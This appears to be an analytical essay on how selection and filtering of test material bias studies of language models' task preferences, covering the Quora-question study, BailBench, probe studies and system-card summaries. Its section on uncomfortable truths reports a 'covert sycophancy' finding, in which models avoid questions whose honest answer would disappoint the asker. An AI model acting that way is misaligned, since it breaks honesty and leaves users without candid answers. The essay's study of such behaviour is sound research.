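| Avoidance of obscene questions | −463 Elo | Probably too small, but based on few questions | Low |
| Avoidance of uncomfortable truths | −310 Elo | Could go either way | Low |
| Preference for leisure questions | First in nearly every model | Two biases in opposite directions | Low |
| Agreement between models on question types | Median correlation 0.79 | Too large, because of the leisure questions | Moderate |
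| Coherence rising with capability | Correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles | Could go either way | Low |

### Gaps between question types

After leisure, most models like concept explanation and troubleshooting best. Leisure is nearly always at the top of the 600-point spread, so the nine types that people wrote usually span less than 600 points, and a smaller bias could reorder them.

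Suppose a model gives any clear question an extra 100 points and any advice question 50 points less. On Quora, 80% of concept questions are clear, but only 40% of advice questions are. If researchers pair concept and advice questions at random, they get four kinds of pair:

| Concept question | Advice question | Share of pairs | Concept question's lead | Concept question wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
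| Clear | Clear | 32% | 50 | 57% |
| Clear | Unclear | 48% | 150 | 70% |
| Unclear | Clear | 8% | −50 | 43% |
| Unclear | Unclear | 12% | 50 | 57% |

The concept question wins 62% of the time overall. If a filter removes every unclear question, only the first row is left, and the concept question wins 57% of the time.

Both numbers can be right, because they measure different things. The 62% is how often the model would pick a concept question over an advice question if both came straight from Quora. The 57% is how often it would do so if the two questions were equally clear. The first number is the one needed to predict how a model will treat real requests, and the second is needed to judge whether the model minds giving advice. The scores in "AI Revealed Preferences" are closer to the second, though a reader could easily mistake them for the first.

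In this example the filter shrinks the gap, because the less popular type is also the less clear one. If 40% of concept questions and 80% of advice questions were clear, the average gap in the corpus would be 10 points and the filter would widen it to 50. Troubleshooting may be a real case, since people often describe faults badly and removing unclear questions could have helped it more than most types. Researchers would need to measure clarity by type before filtering to know whether the filter shrank or widened the gap between any two types, and Wang and colleagues don't report that measurement.

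If clarity is worth 100 points, selecting questions for clarity can change the gap between two types' scores by at most 100 points, even if one type is always clear and the other never is. Recommendations and ethical judgments would probably still score low in an unfiltered test, but types with similar scores might change order.

Removing other types of task seems to matter less. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, scored 4,000 tasks from five sources by how readily Google's Gemma-3-27B chose them. They recalculated the scores five times, leaving out one source each time. The remaining tasks' new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.93 to 0.99. This supports the idea that a gap between two types doesn't depend much on which other types are in the study. The recalculation doesn't test what happens when a filter changes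 which questions represent a type.

### Well-written and helpful questions

All 20 models prefer questions they label good or excellent to questions they label poor. The curator and Gemini had already removed many poor questions. This causes range restriction, which means that a feature varies less because a filter has removed one end of its range.

*The Academic Backbone*, a study of British doctors, explains the problem using school exam grades. Medical schools turn down applicants with low grades, so nobody finds out how those applicants would have done in medical exams. Among the students who get in, grades necessarily predict medical exam results less well than they would among all applicants.

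Filtering would also weaken the correlation between how well a question is written and its preference score. Suppose this correlation is 0.5 in the unfiltered corpus, and a filter cuts the standard deviation of writing quality by 40% without changing how much everything else varies. The share of the variance in scores explained by quality then falls from 25% to 11%, and the correlation falls to 0.33.

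*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes between selecting directly on the feature of interest and selecting indirectly, on something related to it. The Quora study did both. The curator rejected questions with bad grammar, and Gemini indirectly removed some badly written questions, because bad writing can make a question hard to answer.

A weaker correlation doesn't mean that the estimated Elo effect is wrong. In the example, improving a question by a given amount still raises its score by as much as before, but researchers are less certain how much that is. The feature analysis in "AI Revealed Preferences" is a form of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a sum of contributions. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter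 (2015) show that this method's estimates are unbiased in large samples, even when records are missing, if the chance that a record goes missing depends only on features in the regression and the regression describes the data correctly.

There are two reasons to think the real effect of quality is larger than the reported one. The first is that the label "poor" covers everything from slightly clumsy questions to unreadable ones. Suppose clumsy questions score 100 points below good ones, unreadable questions score 300 below, and the corpus has equal numbers of each. The average penalty for a poor question is then 200 points, but if the filter removes all the unreadable questions, the researchers will measure only 100.

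The second is that a curator may forgive a fault in a question that is good in other ways. Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, illustrate this with basketball. Height helps, but they found no significant correlation between height and success among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season. Short players reach the NBA only if they are exceptional in other ways, while very tall players may get in mostly on height. Similarly, if the curator accepted clumsy questions only when the subject was lively, the clumsy questions in the study would have unusually lively subjects, and models would seem to dislike clumsy writing less than they do.

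This problem is separate from range restriction, since NBA players' heights range from 5'9" to 7'3". In simulations of university admissions, Huber and colleagues found that this problem can distort results even when a university rejects only 5% of applicants, and Gemini rejected 14% of the candidate questions.

Both of these biases make the preference for good writing look smaller. The selection could have created a false preference only by keeping clumsy questions mainly when they were dull, and it's hard to see why anyone would do that. The direction of this finding is therefore one of the most reliable in the study. The bias may also be small, because the 314 extra questions in the feature analysis passed Gemini's filter but apparently not the curator's, so they probably include some clumsy writing.

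The 204-point preference for questions where an answer could be very helpful is probably underestimated for the same reason, since Gemini removed questions it classified as unanswerable. But any two models gave a question the same helpfulness label only 61% of the time, so the questions Gemini removed might not have been labeled unhelpful in the analysis.

### Risky and obscene questions

Models avoid questions that they label high-risk, with an effect of −120 Elo points relative to no-risk questions. All of these questions had passed Gemini's harmfulness filter, so they are mostly borderline cases, such as a question about mixing alcohol with a common medicine. The figure is therefore weak evidence about requests for help with a crime.

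This makes it misleading to compare −120 with the −310 points for uncomfortable truths and conclude that models mind giving unwelcome answers more than twice as much as dangerous ones. The filter was instructed to remove harmful questions and had no instruction about uncomfortable ones, so it cut out the most harmful questions but left the range of uncomfortable ones mostly intact. If half of the high-risk questions in the corpus were borderline, at −120, and the other half were blatant, at −500, the average would be −310, the same as for uncomfortable truths.

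Gilg and colleagues show that researchers can include harmful requests. One of their five sources was a collection of harmful requests, 500 of which they paired with harmless rewrites on the same topics. They trained a simple program to predict a model's choices from its internal activity, and it scored the harmful versions well below the harmless ones. Its scores aren't on the Elo scale, so researchers can't use them to estimate how much larger than 120 points the effect would be in an unfiltered Quora study.

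The largest effect in the feature analysis is for obscenity, at −463 points. Wang and colleagues' obscenity labels are 94% "none", so for an average model only about 31 of the 514 questions are labeled "mild" or "explicit". If 15 of those are explicit and question scores have a standard deviation of 150 points, the standard error is at least 39 points. The effect is about 12 times that size, so models almost certainly do avoid explicit questions, but a different 15 questions could easily have given −400 or −520.

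Filtering probably made this effect look too small, because the crudest questions were the most likely to fail the filter. But the labels could have inflated it, because each model labelled the questions itself and might have been more likely to call a question explicit if it disliked the question for some other reason. The researchers note that using models' own labels instead of the majority's makes an especially large difference to the results for explicit questions and uncomfortable truths. They take the strong effect under models' own labels as further evidence of aversion, since a model avoids what it considers explicit even when other models disagree. That is plausible, but the data would look much the same if a model's dislike of a question influenced its label.

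Selection could also affect some of the smaller findings. Models prefer questions with a distressed tone, but a harmfulness filter may remove questions from the people in the worst distress, such as those who mention suicide, so the result may not apply to them. Models also slightly avoid questions about a particular country or culture. If the filter removed more questions written in non-native English, the remaining questions about India, for example, would be better written than usual, and the measured avoidance would be too small.

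### Uncomfortable truths

A question has a high "uncomfortable truth" label if the person asking would probably not welcome an honest answer. An example might be "Is my novel good enough to publish if 40 agents have rejected it?" All 20 models strongly avoid such questions. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model can avoid disappointing people by picking a different question.

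Selection could bias this result by creating a link between two traits that are unrelated in the corpus. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, illustrate this with two coins and a bell. Someone tosses both coins and rings the bell if at least one lands heads. The coins don't affect each other, but among the tosses where the bell rang, a tail on one coin means the other is a head. Statisticians call this collider bias because two causes "collide" in one effect, and choosing cases by that effect makes the causes look related.

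In a preference study, acceptance by the curator plays the part of the bell. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 questions, half of them with uncomfortable answers and half of them lively, and the two traits are unrelated. The curator accepts 90% of the questions, except that a question that is both dull and uncomfortable has only a 10% chance:

| | Lively | Dull | Share lively after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
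| Comfortable | 225 of 250 kept | 225 of 250 kept | 50% |
| Uncomfortable | 225 of 250 kept | 25 of 250 kept | 90% |

The uncomfortable questions in the study are now much livelier than the comfortable ones. If models give lively questions an extra 100 points, the uncomfortable questions get a 40-point advantage that they wouldn't have in the corpus, so the models' aversion to them would look 40 points too small.

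The bias could also have made the aversion look too large. A harmfulness filter might remove mainly the provocative uncomfortable questions and leave the dull ones. The language model that picked the 314 extra questions could also have exaggerated the aversion if it chose obvious examples of uncomfortable truths, since models may avoid those more than typical ones.

Wang and colleagues' analysis gives some protection against selection bias because it estimates the effects of all 15 features together. One feature, intellectual appeal, probably captures part of what makes a question lively. Bartlett and colleagues show that selection on features in the regression does not bias the estimates if the regression is correctly specified. Bias can still come from unlabelled traits that affect both selection and the model's choices.

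The 15 features omit an important trait, the action type. Uncomfortable truths are probably more common in relationship advice and ethical judgments than in factual lookup, and models avoid ethical judgments whether or not the answer is uncomfortable. Suppose uncomfortable answers have no effect on models' preferences, but relationship and ethical questions score 200 points lower than other types. If those two types make up 70% of the questions with uncomfortable answers and 20% of the rest, the analysis could still show an effect of −100 points for uncomfortable truths. Choosing equal numbers of each type probably changed the actual percentages, and therefore the size of this error. The researchers have released the action type labels, so adding them to the analysis would be an easy check.

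Only a large bias could explain the whole finding. Munafò and colleagues looked for a link between mothers' education and a genetic score for smoking in a long-running study of families in south-west England. They found none among about 7,000 people, with an odds ratio of 1.01. In a selected subgroup of 791, the odds ratio was 1.20, equivalent to about 32 Elo points. The effect of uncomfortable truths is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 6. Biases in other studies may be larger than in this one, but the covert sycophancy finding probably isn't just a product of selection, even if the true effect isn't close to −310.

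### Leisure questions

Two biases pull the leisure result in opposite directions.

The leisure questions would have won by more against a random sample from Quora, because the human questions they competed with were chosen for their clarity. If clear questions gain 100 points and 60% of Quora questions are clear, choosing only clear ones raised the human questions' average score by 40 points.

The second bias favours the finding, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) had language models choose between a person's and a model's description of the same item. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and reports that five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time. People picked GPT-4's descriptions 36% of the time. The models'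 choices correspond to a lead of about 210 to 510 Elo points, as large as the leisure questions' lead in many models.

The effect on one-line questions could be much smaller, because product descriptions are several sentences of sales writing, while the leisure questions are short and deliberately casual. Part of the effect may come from better writing, since Laurito and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-4's versions of scientific abstracts at a ratio of 0.60. But the possible bias is large enough that researchers shouldn't ignore it.

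Żatuchin's results suggest that leaving out the choices of Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote the leisure questions, wouldn't help much. On average, models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how attractive the text was to all five models tested, and the true figure could be zero. The data would very probably have revealed an advantage of five points. If models share a preference for model-written text, all 20 models in the Quora study could favour Llama's questions. However, Żatuchin tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and has a commercial interest in the answer through running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

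To separate the subject of a question from its author, researchers would need all four combinations of the two. The scores in this example are made up:

| Subject | Written by people | Written by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0 | 150 |
| Contemplative | 250 | 400 |

Wang and colleagues compared the top left of this table with the bottom right. In this example, they would find a 400-point preference for leisure. The other two groups show that 250 of those points come from the subject and 150 from the author.

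Both missing groups would be easy to make. Quora users ask about memory, silence and imperfection, so researchers could take 20 such questions from the corpus. They could also give Llama ordinary answers about laptops or recipes and ask it for matching questions, using the prompt that produced the leisure questions. They should then use the same filters and the same curator for all four groups.

Wang and colleagues present the taste for leisure as an emergent preference that training objectives don't explain. That argument depends on models liking the abstract subjects themselves. If the models mostly like the way Llama writes, a preference for familiar text could explain their choices.

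### Agreement between models

The leisure questions seem to account for some of the agreement between models' rankings of question types. If two models both rank leisure first and their rankings of all ten types have a correlation of 0.79, the median in the study, then their rankings of the nine human-written types have a correlation of 0.71. The second correlation is still strong, and it's a better guide to how similarly models rank the questions people ask.

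The median correlation for individual questions is 0.63, and filtering probably reduced it. All models avoid explicit questions, so a study that included many of them would show more agreement. The filters removed many of them, which left a larger share of questions that models might reasonably disagree about.

The occupational tasks, which the researchers cut down at random, show less agreement, with a median of 0.53 for sectors and 0.46 for tasks. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this difference to the hand-picked questions. The occupational experiment has much longer prompts and no leisure category, and models that don't reason before answering show a larger position bias there.

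### Coherence and capability

More capable models make fewer circular choices between Quora questions and have stronger preferences. A model's score on an intelligence index has a correlation of −0.67 with its rate of circular choices and 0.51 with the strength of its preferences.

Every model saw the same questions, so the choice of questions can't create such a trend by itself. It could strengthen or weaken the trend only if it affected some models more than others, because an equal effect would shift all their results together.

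Suppose a weak model has an average preference strength of 0.20 on pairs of clear questions, and a capable model has 0.30. Suppose also that half the pairs in a study include one unclear question, and that the weak model stays at 0.20 on those pairs. The capable model may be better at spotting unclear questions and avoid them, which would raise its strength to 0.40 on those pairs. The difference between the models would then be 0.15 across all pairs, and filtering out the unclear questions would reduce it to 0.10, understating the trend. But if unclear questions confuse the capable model and its strength drops to 0.20 on those pairs, the difference across all pairs would be only 0.05, and filtering would raise it to 0.10, exaggerating the trend.

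The trend in strength also appears in the occupational tasks, where the correlation is 0.55. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend in stated preferences about outcomes such as receiving a kayak. So the trend is unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of the Quora questions.

The evidence for the trend in coherence is weaker. When the researchers left out models with a strong position bias, the correlation for Quora questions was still −0.60, but for occupational tasks it was −0.25 and not statistically significant. Only 13 models remained in the occupational-task analysis, so a real trend could easily have gone undetected. It's also possible that the rise in coherence depends partly on the kind of question in the Quora set.

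### Occupations and tedious tasks

Two other experiments in "AI Revealed Preferences" didn't use Quora questions, so Gemini's filters and the curator can't have affected them. The choice of tasks could still have biased them.

In the occupational experiment, models prefer professional, scientific and technical work and avoid real estate, retail and finance. The researchers chose at random from the available tasks, so any selection bias would come mainly from how OpenAI built the benchmark. If its real estate tasks are unusually dry, models may be avoiding those tasks rather than real estate in general.

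In the tedium experiment, models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They choose the shorter one more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar length, and this difference grows with capability. The correlation between capability and the difference is 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that don't reason, it is 0.58, which isn't statistically significant.

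Both options in a trial are the same kind of task, so a difference in clarity can't explain the choice. But there are only six kinds of task, three tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Only the tedious tasks have one correct answer for each item, so models may be avoiding long lists of answers that could be wrong, rather than tedium. To tell these apart, researchers could add logic puzzles, which have correct answers but are less repetitive, and a dull task with no correct answer, such as writing 80 polite email sign-offs.

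## How do other preference studies choose their material, and does it matter?

Other researchers have taken their material from chat logs, existing test sets, and lists that people or language models wrote for the purpose. Models avoid harmful requests in nearly all the material that includes them. Other findings appear in only one set of questions, and models' attitude to ethical questions seems to reverse from one set to another.

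### Leaving real conversations

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) studied when models leave a conversation if they have the option, which the paper calls bailing. Forced-choice trials don't offer this option. A model could bail by calling a tool, writing a special string, or answering a message that interrupted the conversation to ask whether it wanted to continue. The instructions said that bailing wouldn't affect the conversation, so the choice to bail falls somewhere between a stated and a revealed preference.

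Ensign and colleagues started with real conversations from two collections. WildChat contains a million chats by people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers collect the logs. ShareGPT contains 95,000 transcripts from a website where people post their chats. Neither is a random sample of chatbot use, since people probably don't post their dullest conversations or volunteer their most private ones. But nobody had selected the conversations for being clear or harmless. Ensign and colleagues kept the 409,938 English conversations in WildChat and used a quarter of WildChat to save money.

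They replayed these conversations with three small or medium-sized models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and GLM-4-32B. Each model responded to the user messages in turn, with the earlier messages in its context. The share of conversations in which a model bailed at least once ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

Ensign and colleagues think these rates are too high, for two reasons. One is that OpenAI's models had written the earlier replies in each conversation. To test whether this mattered, they took a separate set of requests, inserted replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, and asked other models whether they wanted to leave. Bail rates rose to as much as four times their usual level. GPT-4 had mostly given the same one-line refusal, which might have explained the increase, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's more varied replies had a similar effect.

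The other reason is that some bails were misunderstandings. When a user had been asking Qwen to rephrase sentences, it sometimes treated the question about leaving as the next sentence to rephrase. Mistakes like this made up 1,852 of Qwen's 8,319 bails on WildChat, or 22%. Dividing the raw rates by four and allowing for false bails gives the paper's corrected range of 0.06% to 7%. This range applies the largest correction to every model, and the 22% false-bail rate comes from one model and one method, so many of the true rates probably lie between the raw and corrected figures.

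The researchers used a language model to find the false bails. When they asked it whether the user had forgotten to include necessary information, it also flagged messages with typos, such as "hi ther". They had to combine this question with a second one to get acceptable results. This kind of mistake matters for any study that uses a model to filter its material for quality.

### From real conversations to BailBench

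Ensign and colleagues decided that the real conversations were unsuitable for comparing many models. Sexual content appeared in 3,614 of the conversations where a model bailed, and it triggered bailing so strongly that it overrode everything else in the text. Another 622 were about hypnosis, usually with a sexual slant, and 728 were about fish dying from farts, probably all from one user. The remaining conversations were repetitive, contained a lot of irrelevant context, and often fitted several categories.

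If the 728 fish conversations were among Qwen's 8,319 bails, one person accounted for almost 9% of them. Randomly sampling conversations doesn't prevent this, because someone who starts hundreds of similar chats has hundreds of chances to enter the study, just as a Quora question with ten different wordings has ten chances.

The researchers therefore built their own set of requests, called BailBench. They sorted Qwen's bails into types of situation with the help of software that groups conversations, and took finer categories of harm from HarmBench, an existing collection of harmful requests. This gave them 163 categories, and DeepSeek R1, a language model, wrote ten requests for each. The researchers then curated the 1,630 requests by hand, generated replacements where necessary, and reworded any that a model could mistake for an innocent request for information.

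The rewording removed borderline requests from BailBench, whereas the filter in the Quora study left mostly borderline questions. Ensign and colleagues admit that the remaining requests can seem "comically evil". One asks how to spread fake evacuation routes during wildfires to send people into danger. A model's reaction to such a request is weak evidence of how it would react to a question about mixing alcohol with a common medicine.

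BailBench also gives every category equal weight, and 1,460 of its 1,630 requests are about harm. Suppose a model bails on 3% of harmful requests and 1% of others. It would bail on 2.8% of BailBench requests, but on only 1.04% of its users' requests if 2% of those were harmful. Ensign and colleagues warn against reading BailBench rates as real-world rates, and describe the set as a diagnostic tool that should cover many situations, even rare ones.

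The real conversations were still useful because they revealed situations the researchers might not have thought of. Qwen sometimes bailed after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, apparently because it had lost confidence in its accuracy. Models also bailed when a user pretended to be the assistant or brought up something disgusting. Researchers writing a test from scratch would probably have concentrated on harmful requests and abusive users.

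But the list of situations came from one model's bails. If another model tends to leave during tedious editing work and Qwen doesn't, BailBench may have no category for that work. The benchmark also contains only single messages, so it leaves out users who become abusive over time, long role-plays, and people who keep repeating a request after the model refuses.

### Do the two sets give different answers?

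Median bail rates on BailBench were 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models. These are lower than one would expect, since BailBench consists of situations in which a model had already bailed. The 32% rate on real conversations is the highest of several rates for three models, so comparing it with these medians would exaggerate the difference.

We can roughly estimate a real-world rate for one model and one method. Qwen bailed 8,319 times in response to the interrupting message, across about 102,000 WildChat conversations, which is a rate of about 8% if each bail was in a separate conversation. Removing the false bails reduces the rate to 6.3%, and dividing by four, the largest correction for borrowed replies, reduces it to 1.6%. The range from 1.6% to 6.3% includes the 3.9% median for similar models on BailBench, so bail rates on WildChat and BailBench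 may not differ much.

Real conversations and BailBench differ more clearly in how often models bail without also refusing the request. This happened in 0% to 13% of cases on real conversations across the three models, and in at most 2% of cases on BailBench for Qwen. The mix of requests could explain the difference, because nine in ten BailBench requests are harmful and models refuse many of those. In real conversations, a model has more opportunities to leave over something it would never refuse to discuss, such as its own mistake.

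Even so, the choice of requests is only one of several differences between the sets. In a real conversation, the model can bail after every message. If it has a 2% chance of bailing each time, it will bail in 9.6% of conversations with five user messages, but on only 2% of single requests. The misunderstandings about rephrasing and missing documents never occurred on BailBench. And when the researchers inserted another model's replies, bail rates rose by up to a factor of four, even though the model, method and requests stayed the same. Bail rates in two studies could therefore differ by a factor of four without any selection bias.

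Ensign and colleagues also found that models bailed on substantially different requests depending on whether the bail method was the tool, the string or the interrupting message. Changing the wording within one method mostly changed how often models bailed, not which categories of request they bailed on.

### A pool that keeps harmful tasks

Gilg and colleagues built a pool of 6,000 tasks from five existing sources and deliberately kept harmful ones. Of the 4,000 tasks they used for scoring, about a quarter were real requests from WildChat, a quarter were short instructions from a training set called Alpaca, and a quarter were competition maths problems. Another 15% came from a set that puts a model's values in conflict, and 10% came from BailBench. This mix doesn't match what any chatbot receives from its users, but it covers a much wider range of harm and difficulty than the Quora questions.

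Keeping the harmful tasks visibly changed what the study could find. Among the tasks with the most precise scores, Gemma-3-27B's three least preferred were about bribing employees to leak information, falsely advertising herbal supplements, and making fake videos of satisfied customers. A harmfulness filter would probably have removed all three.

Including such tasks had little effect on the other tasks' scores. When the researchers recalculated the scores without each source in turn, removing BailBench changed the remaining scores least and removing Alpaca changed them most. This is partly because Alpaca supplied a quarter of the tasks, so removing it also removed more of the comparisons that determine the other scores.

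Gilg and colleagues used language models to sort the tasks into topics such as maths, coding and fiction. In two trial runs of 300 tasks each, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash labelled the tasks separately. The researchers read a random sample and every task the models disagreed on, then improved the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the full pool. The researchers checked its labels against Gemini's on 2,822 tasks, and the two models chose the same main topic for 88.2% of them.

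This leaves about 330 tasks on which the models disagreed. The check also covered only tasks with labels that both models used, so agreement on the whole pool may be lower. But a wrong label matters less here than in the Quora study, because the labels didn't determine which tasks stayed in the pool. For example, a maths problem that Claude labelled as coding still got a preference score.

The researchers tested whether their program for predicting preference scores from a model's internal activity would work on unfamiliar topics. They trained it on 13 of the 14 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each topic.

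| Model | Correlation with actual scores, familiar topics | Correlation with actual scores, topics left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The predictions got only slightly worse for Gemma. For Qwen, they explained 76% of the variation in scores, down from 89%. A second program, which used only a general-purpose representation of the task's text, did worse on familiar topics and fell further behind on new ones. Some of what shapes a model's preferences therefore seems common to many topics. The test doesn't show that the predictions would work on a new source of tasks, because the topics left out came from the same five sources as the rest.

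### Questions that models and templates write

Researchers can have a language model write as many questions as they need instead of filtering a corpus. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when someone else has written part of their reply. The researchers needed questions on which a model had a settled preference, so that they could insert the opposite answer. GPT-5 wrote simple choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

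They then reworded each question seven times and kept it for a particular model only if the model gave the same answer every time. The study therefore selects questions using the same preferences it measures. A model that answered at random would answer consistently on about one question in 64. A model that picked its favourite answer 80% of the time would do so on only 21%, or about 320 questions. The researchers dropped any model with fewer than 327 stable preferences, which left eight of the original 22.

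Removing the questions a model answers inconsistently is sensible for an experiment that needs firm preferences to contradict. But the remaining questions can't be used to show that models have consistent preferences, since the inconsistent answers have been removed. Each model also gets its own set of questions, so the researchers warn that results for different models aren't directly comparable.

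A small pool of tasks can be adequate if the researchers vary something other than the task. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used 60 tasks, 30 creative ones written by people and 30 tedious ones produced from a template. Comparing creative with tedious tasks in this pool would also mean comparing human writing with template writing. But the study varied who benefits from the task. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that gave different accounts of chatbot users' motives, then had each copy choose between tasks framed to benefit the user, someone else, the model or nobody.

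The original model's preference for helping the user over a third party was 1.57 on the study's scale, compared with 0.15 for the copy that had read about exploitative users. Both models chose from the same pool of tasks, so an unusually dull or attractive pool can't by itself explain the difference. The pattern was less clear when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo.

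*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether preferences carry over between differently chosen sets. The researchers drew 200 numbers at random, took the 200 most common male and female names from US census data, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash invent 200 city names, one of which was a duplicate. They then asked models which of two items they preferred.

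Models tended to prefer names that start with a vowel, for both people and cities. They avoided long city names but showed no preference about the length of people's names. A study that used only city names might have concluded that models dislike long names in general.

The city names also had a problem that the census names didn't, because Gemini had produced them in runs, such as several cities named after seasons followed by several named after compass directions. Models generally preferred the types of name that Gemini had produced later, though some preferred the earlier names within each type. Generating a list with a language model may therefore introduce patterns that affect the choices.

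Blumer and colleagues also show how easily chance can produce an apparent preference in a set of 200 items. They ranked the numbers at random and decided each comparison by that ranking. In one of three simulations, the larger number won only 41% of the time, which looks like a mild dislike of large numbers. The real models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, so a random ranking is unlikely to explain their preference.

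### Lists of outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to state preferences between written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak. There is no obvious population of possible outcomes to sample fairly, whereas Quora questions at least have a natural frequency on Quora. Any ranking therefore applies only to the outcomes on the list, and an average over the list has no clear meaning.

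*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses the same approach for 28 combinations of a model and a type of outcome. In each, the fitted scores correctly predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The researchers then told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The outcomes came from the top and bottom thirds of each model's ranking, which should make any effect on the quality of the work easier to detect. The paper's conclusion that preferences can fail to become incentives is therefore unlikely to result from using outcomes that the models barely distinguished.

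*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about a similar competition experiment, reports that most rankings were sensible and much the same across models. For example, models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer. It also reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims more than Christians, as earlier research had found. This shows that the result is repeatable, but it would be stronger evidence of a general attitude if it also appeared in tasks where nobody asks the model to compare nationalities or religions.

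Studies with similar material can also get different results because they use different question formats. In one method that Mahajan and colleagues examine, a model first compares every pair of 16 abstract values. It then chooses between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, and each choice counts as a win for all the values that support the chosen action. If the dilemmas usually put honesty on the same side as an unpopular value, honesty's score will fall. A gap between the two rankings could come from how the dilemmas combine values, as well as from a difference between a model's stated preferences and its choices.

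### Anthropic's synthetic tasks

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of this part of the system card, the best predictors of preference in every model tested were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed. Mythos Preview's choices had the strongest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model with a clear preference for tasks that required it to work independently.

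The Quora study had too few high-effort questions to find a preference for difficulty, while Anthropic's tasks varied enough in difficulty to reveal one. However, Wang and colleagues criticise the system cards for measuring preferences on very few dimensions and in only one family of models. A company that tests only its own models can't tell whether a preference is common to language models or results from its own training.

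The preference for difficulty also varies in strength between Claude models. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong about a later system card, reports that Mythos 5 had the strongest preference for difficult, generative and beneficial tasks of any model tested. Its author was relieved, because Claude Opus 4.8 hadn't shown this pattern.

### Which findings recur?

A finding is more convincing if it appears in material that different people chose in different ways, because the same selection bias is unlikely to affect all of it.

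| Finding | Material in which it appears | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Models avoid harmful requests | Quora, WildChat, BailBench, Anthropic's tasks | Reverses when researchers tell a model to act as a cruel character |
| Models avoid sexual or obscene content | Quora, WildChat | Evidence from WildChat comes mainly from one model |
| Models prefer tasks where they can help | Quora, Anthropic's tasks | The two studies may define helpfulness differently |
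| Different models have similar preferences | Quora, occupational tasks, written outcomes, names and numbers | Position bias varies a lot between models |
| Models prefer difficult tasks | Anthropic's tasks | Only Claude models; too few hard questions on Quora |
| Models avoid ethical questions | Quora | Mythos Preview prefers ethical dilemmas |
| Models avoid uncomfortable truths | Quora | No direct test in the other sets |

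The evidence that models are averse to harmful requests is strong, but some of it overlaps. Gilg and colleagues took harmful tasks from BailBench, so the two results don't count as separate confirmations. BailBench's categories, in turn, partly come from HarmBench. Anthropic's tasks and the Quora questions provide more independent support. The size of the aversion is still uncertain, because the Quora questions are mostly borderline and the BailBench requests are mostly blatant.

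The Quora study included very few obscene questions. WildChat adds thousands of conversations with sexual content, and the results agree with the Quora study's. However, models that avoid sex scenes in a long role-play might not avoid a crude question about anatomy.

The results on ethical questions conflict. All 20 models in the Quora study avoided ethical judgments, but *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists high-stakes ethical dilemmas among that model's favourite tasks. Mythos Preview may have different tastes from the other models, or the difference may come from the questions. A Quora question such as "Is it wrong to lie to your boss?" leaves little room for analysis, while a synthetic dilemma can be long, difficult and full of competing considerations. If models like difficult tasks and dislike passing judgment on people, both results could be right. Testing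 the same models on both kinds of question would show which explanation is correct.

The findings on emotional questions may also conflict. Models in the Quora study preferred questions with a distressed tone, but Ensign and colleagues found that emotional intensity could lead a model to leave a conversation. Even writing in capital letters or talking about writer's block was sometimes enough. The Quora study probably included few people in severe distress. The two studies also measure different things, so a model could prefer a distressed question to a dull one and still sometimes leave a long, emotional conversation.

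## How can the bias be measured and corrected?

The most informative way to measure selection bias is to test models on a random sample of unfiltered, uncurated questions. The bias is the difference between the results for the selected questions and those for the random sample. Other remedies take less work, but most of them rely on assumptions about untested questions.

### A random control sample

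For the Quora study, researchers could draw questions at random from all 537,360, label them by action type, and keep the first 20 or 100 of each type. They would remove only questions that are dangerous to answer, and report how many they removed. They would keep garbled, ambiguous and niche questions, and correct wrong labels instead of discarding the questions. Finding 100 questions of a type that makes up 1% of the corpus would mean labelling about 10,000, a quarter as many as Wang and colleagues labelled.

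Researchers have to compare the random questions directly with the selected ones. If they ran two separate studies, the scores in each would average zero, which would hide any bias that affected every type equally. Pairing each random question with nine selected ones avoids this problem. For 180 random questions, that takes 1,620 trials per model, compared with 900 in the original study.

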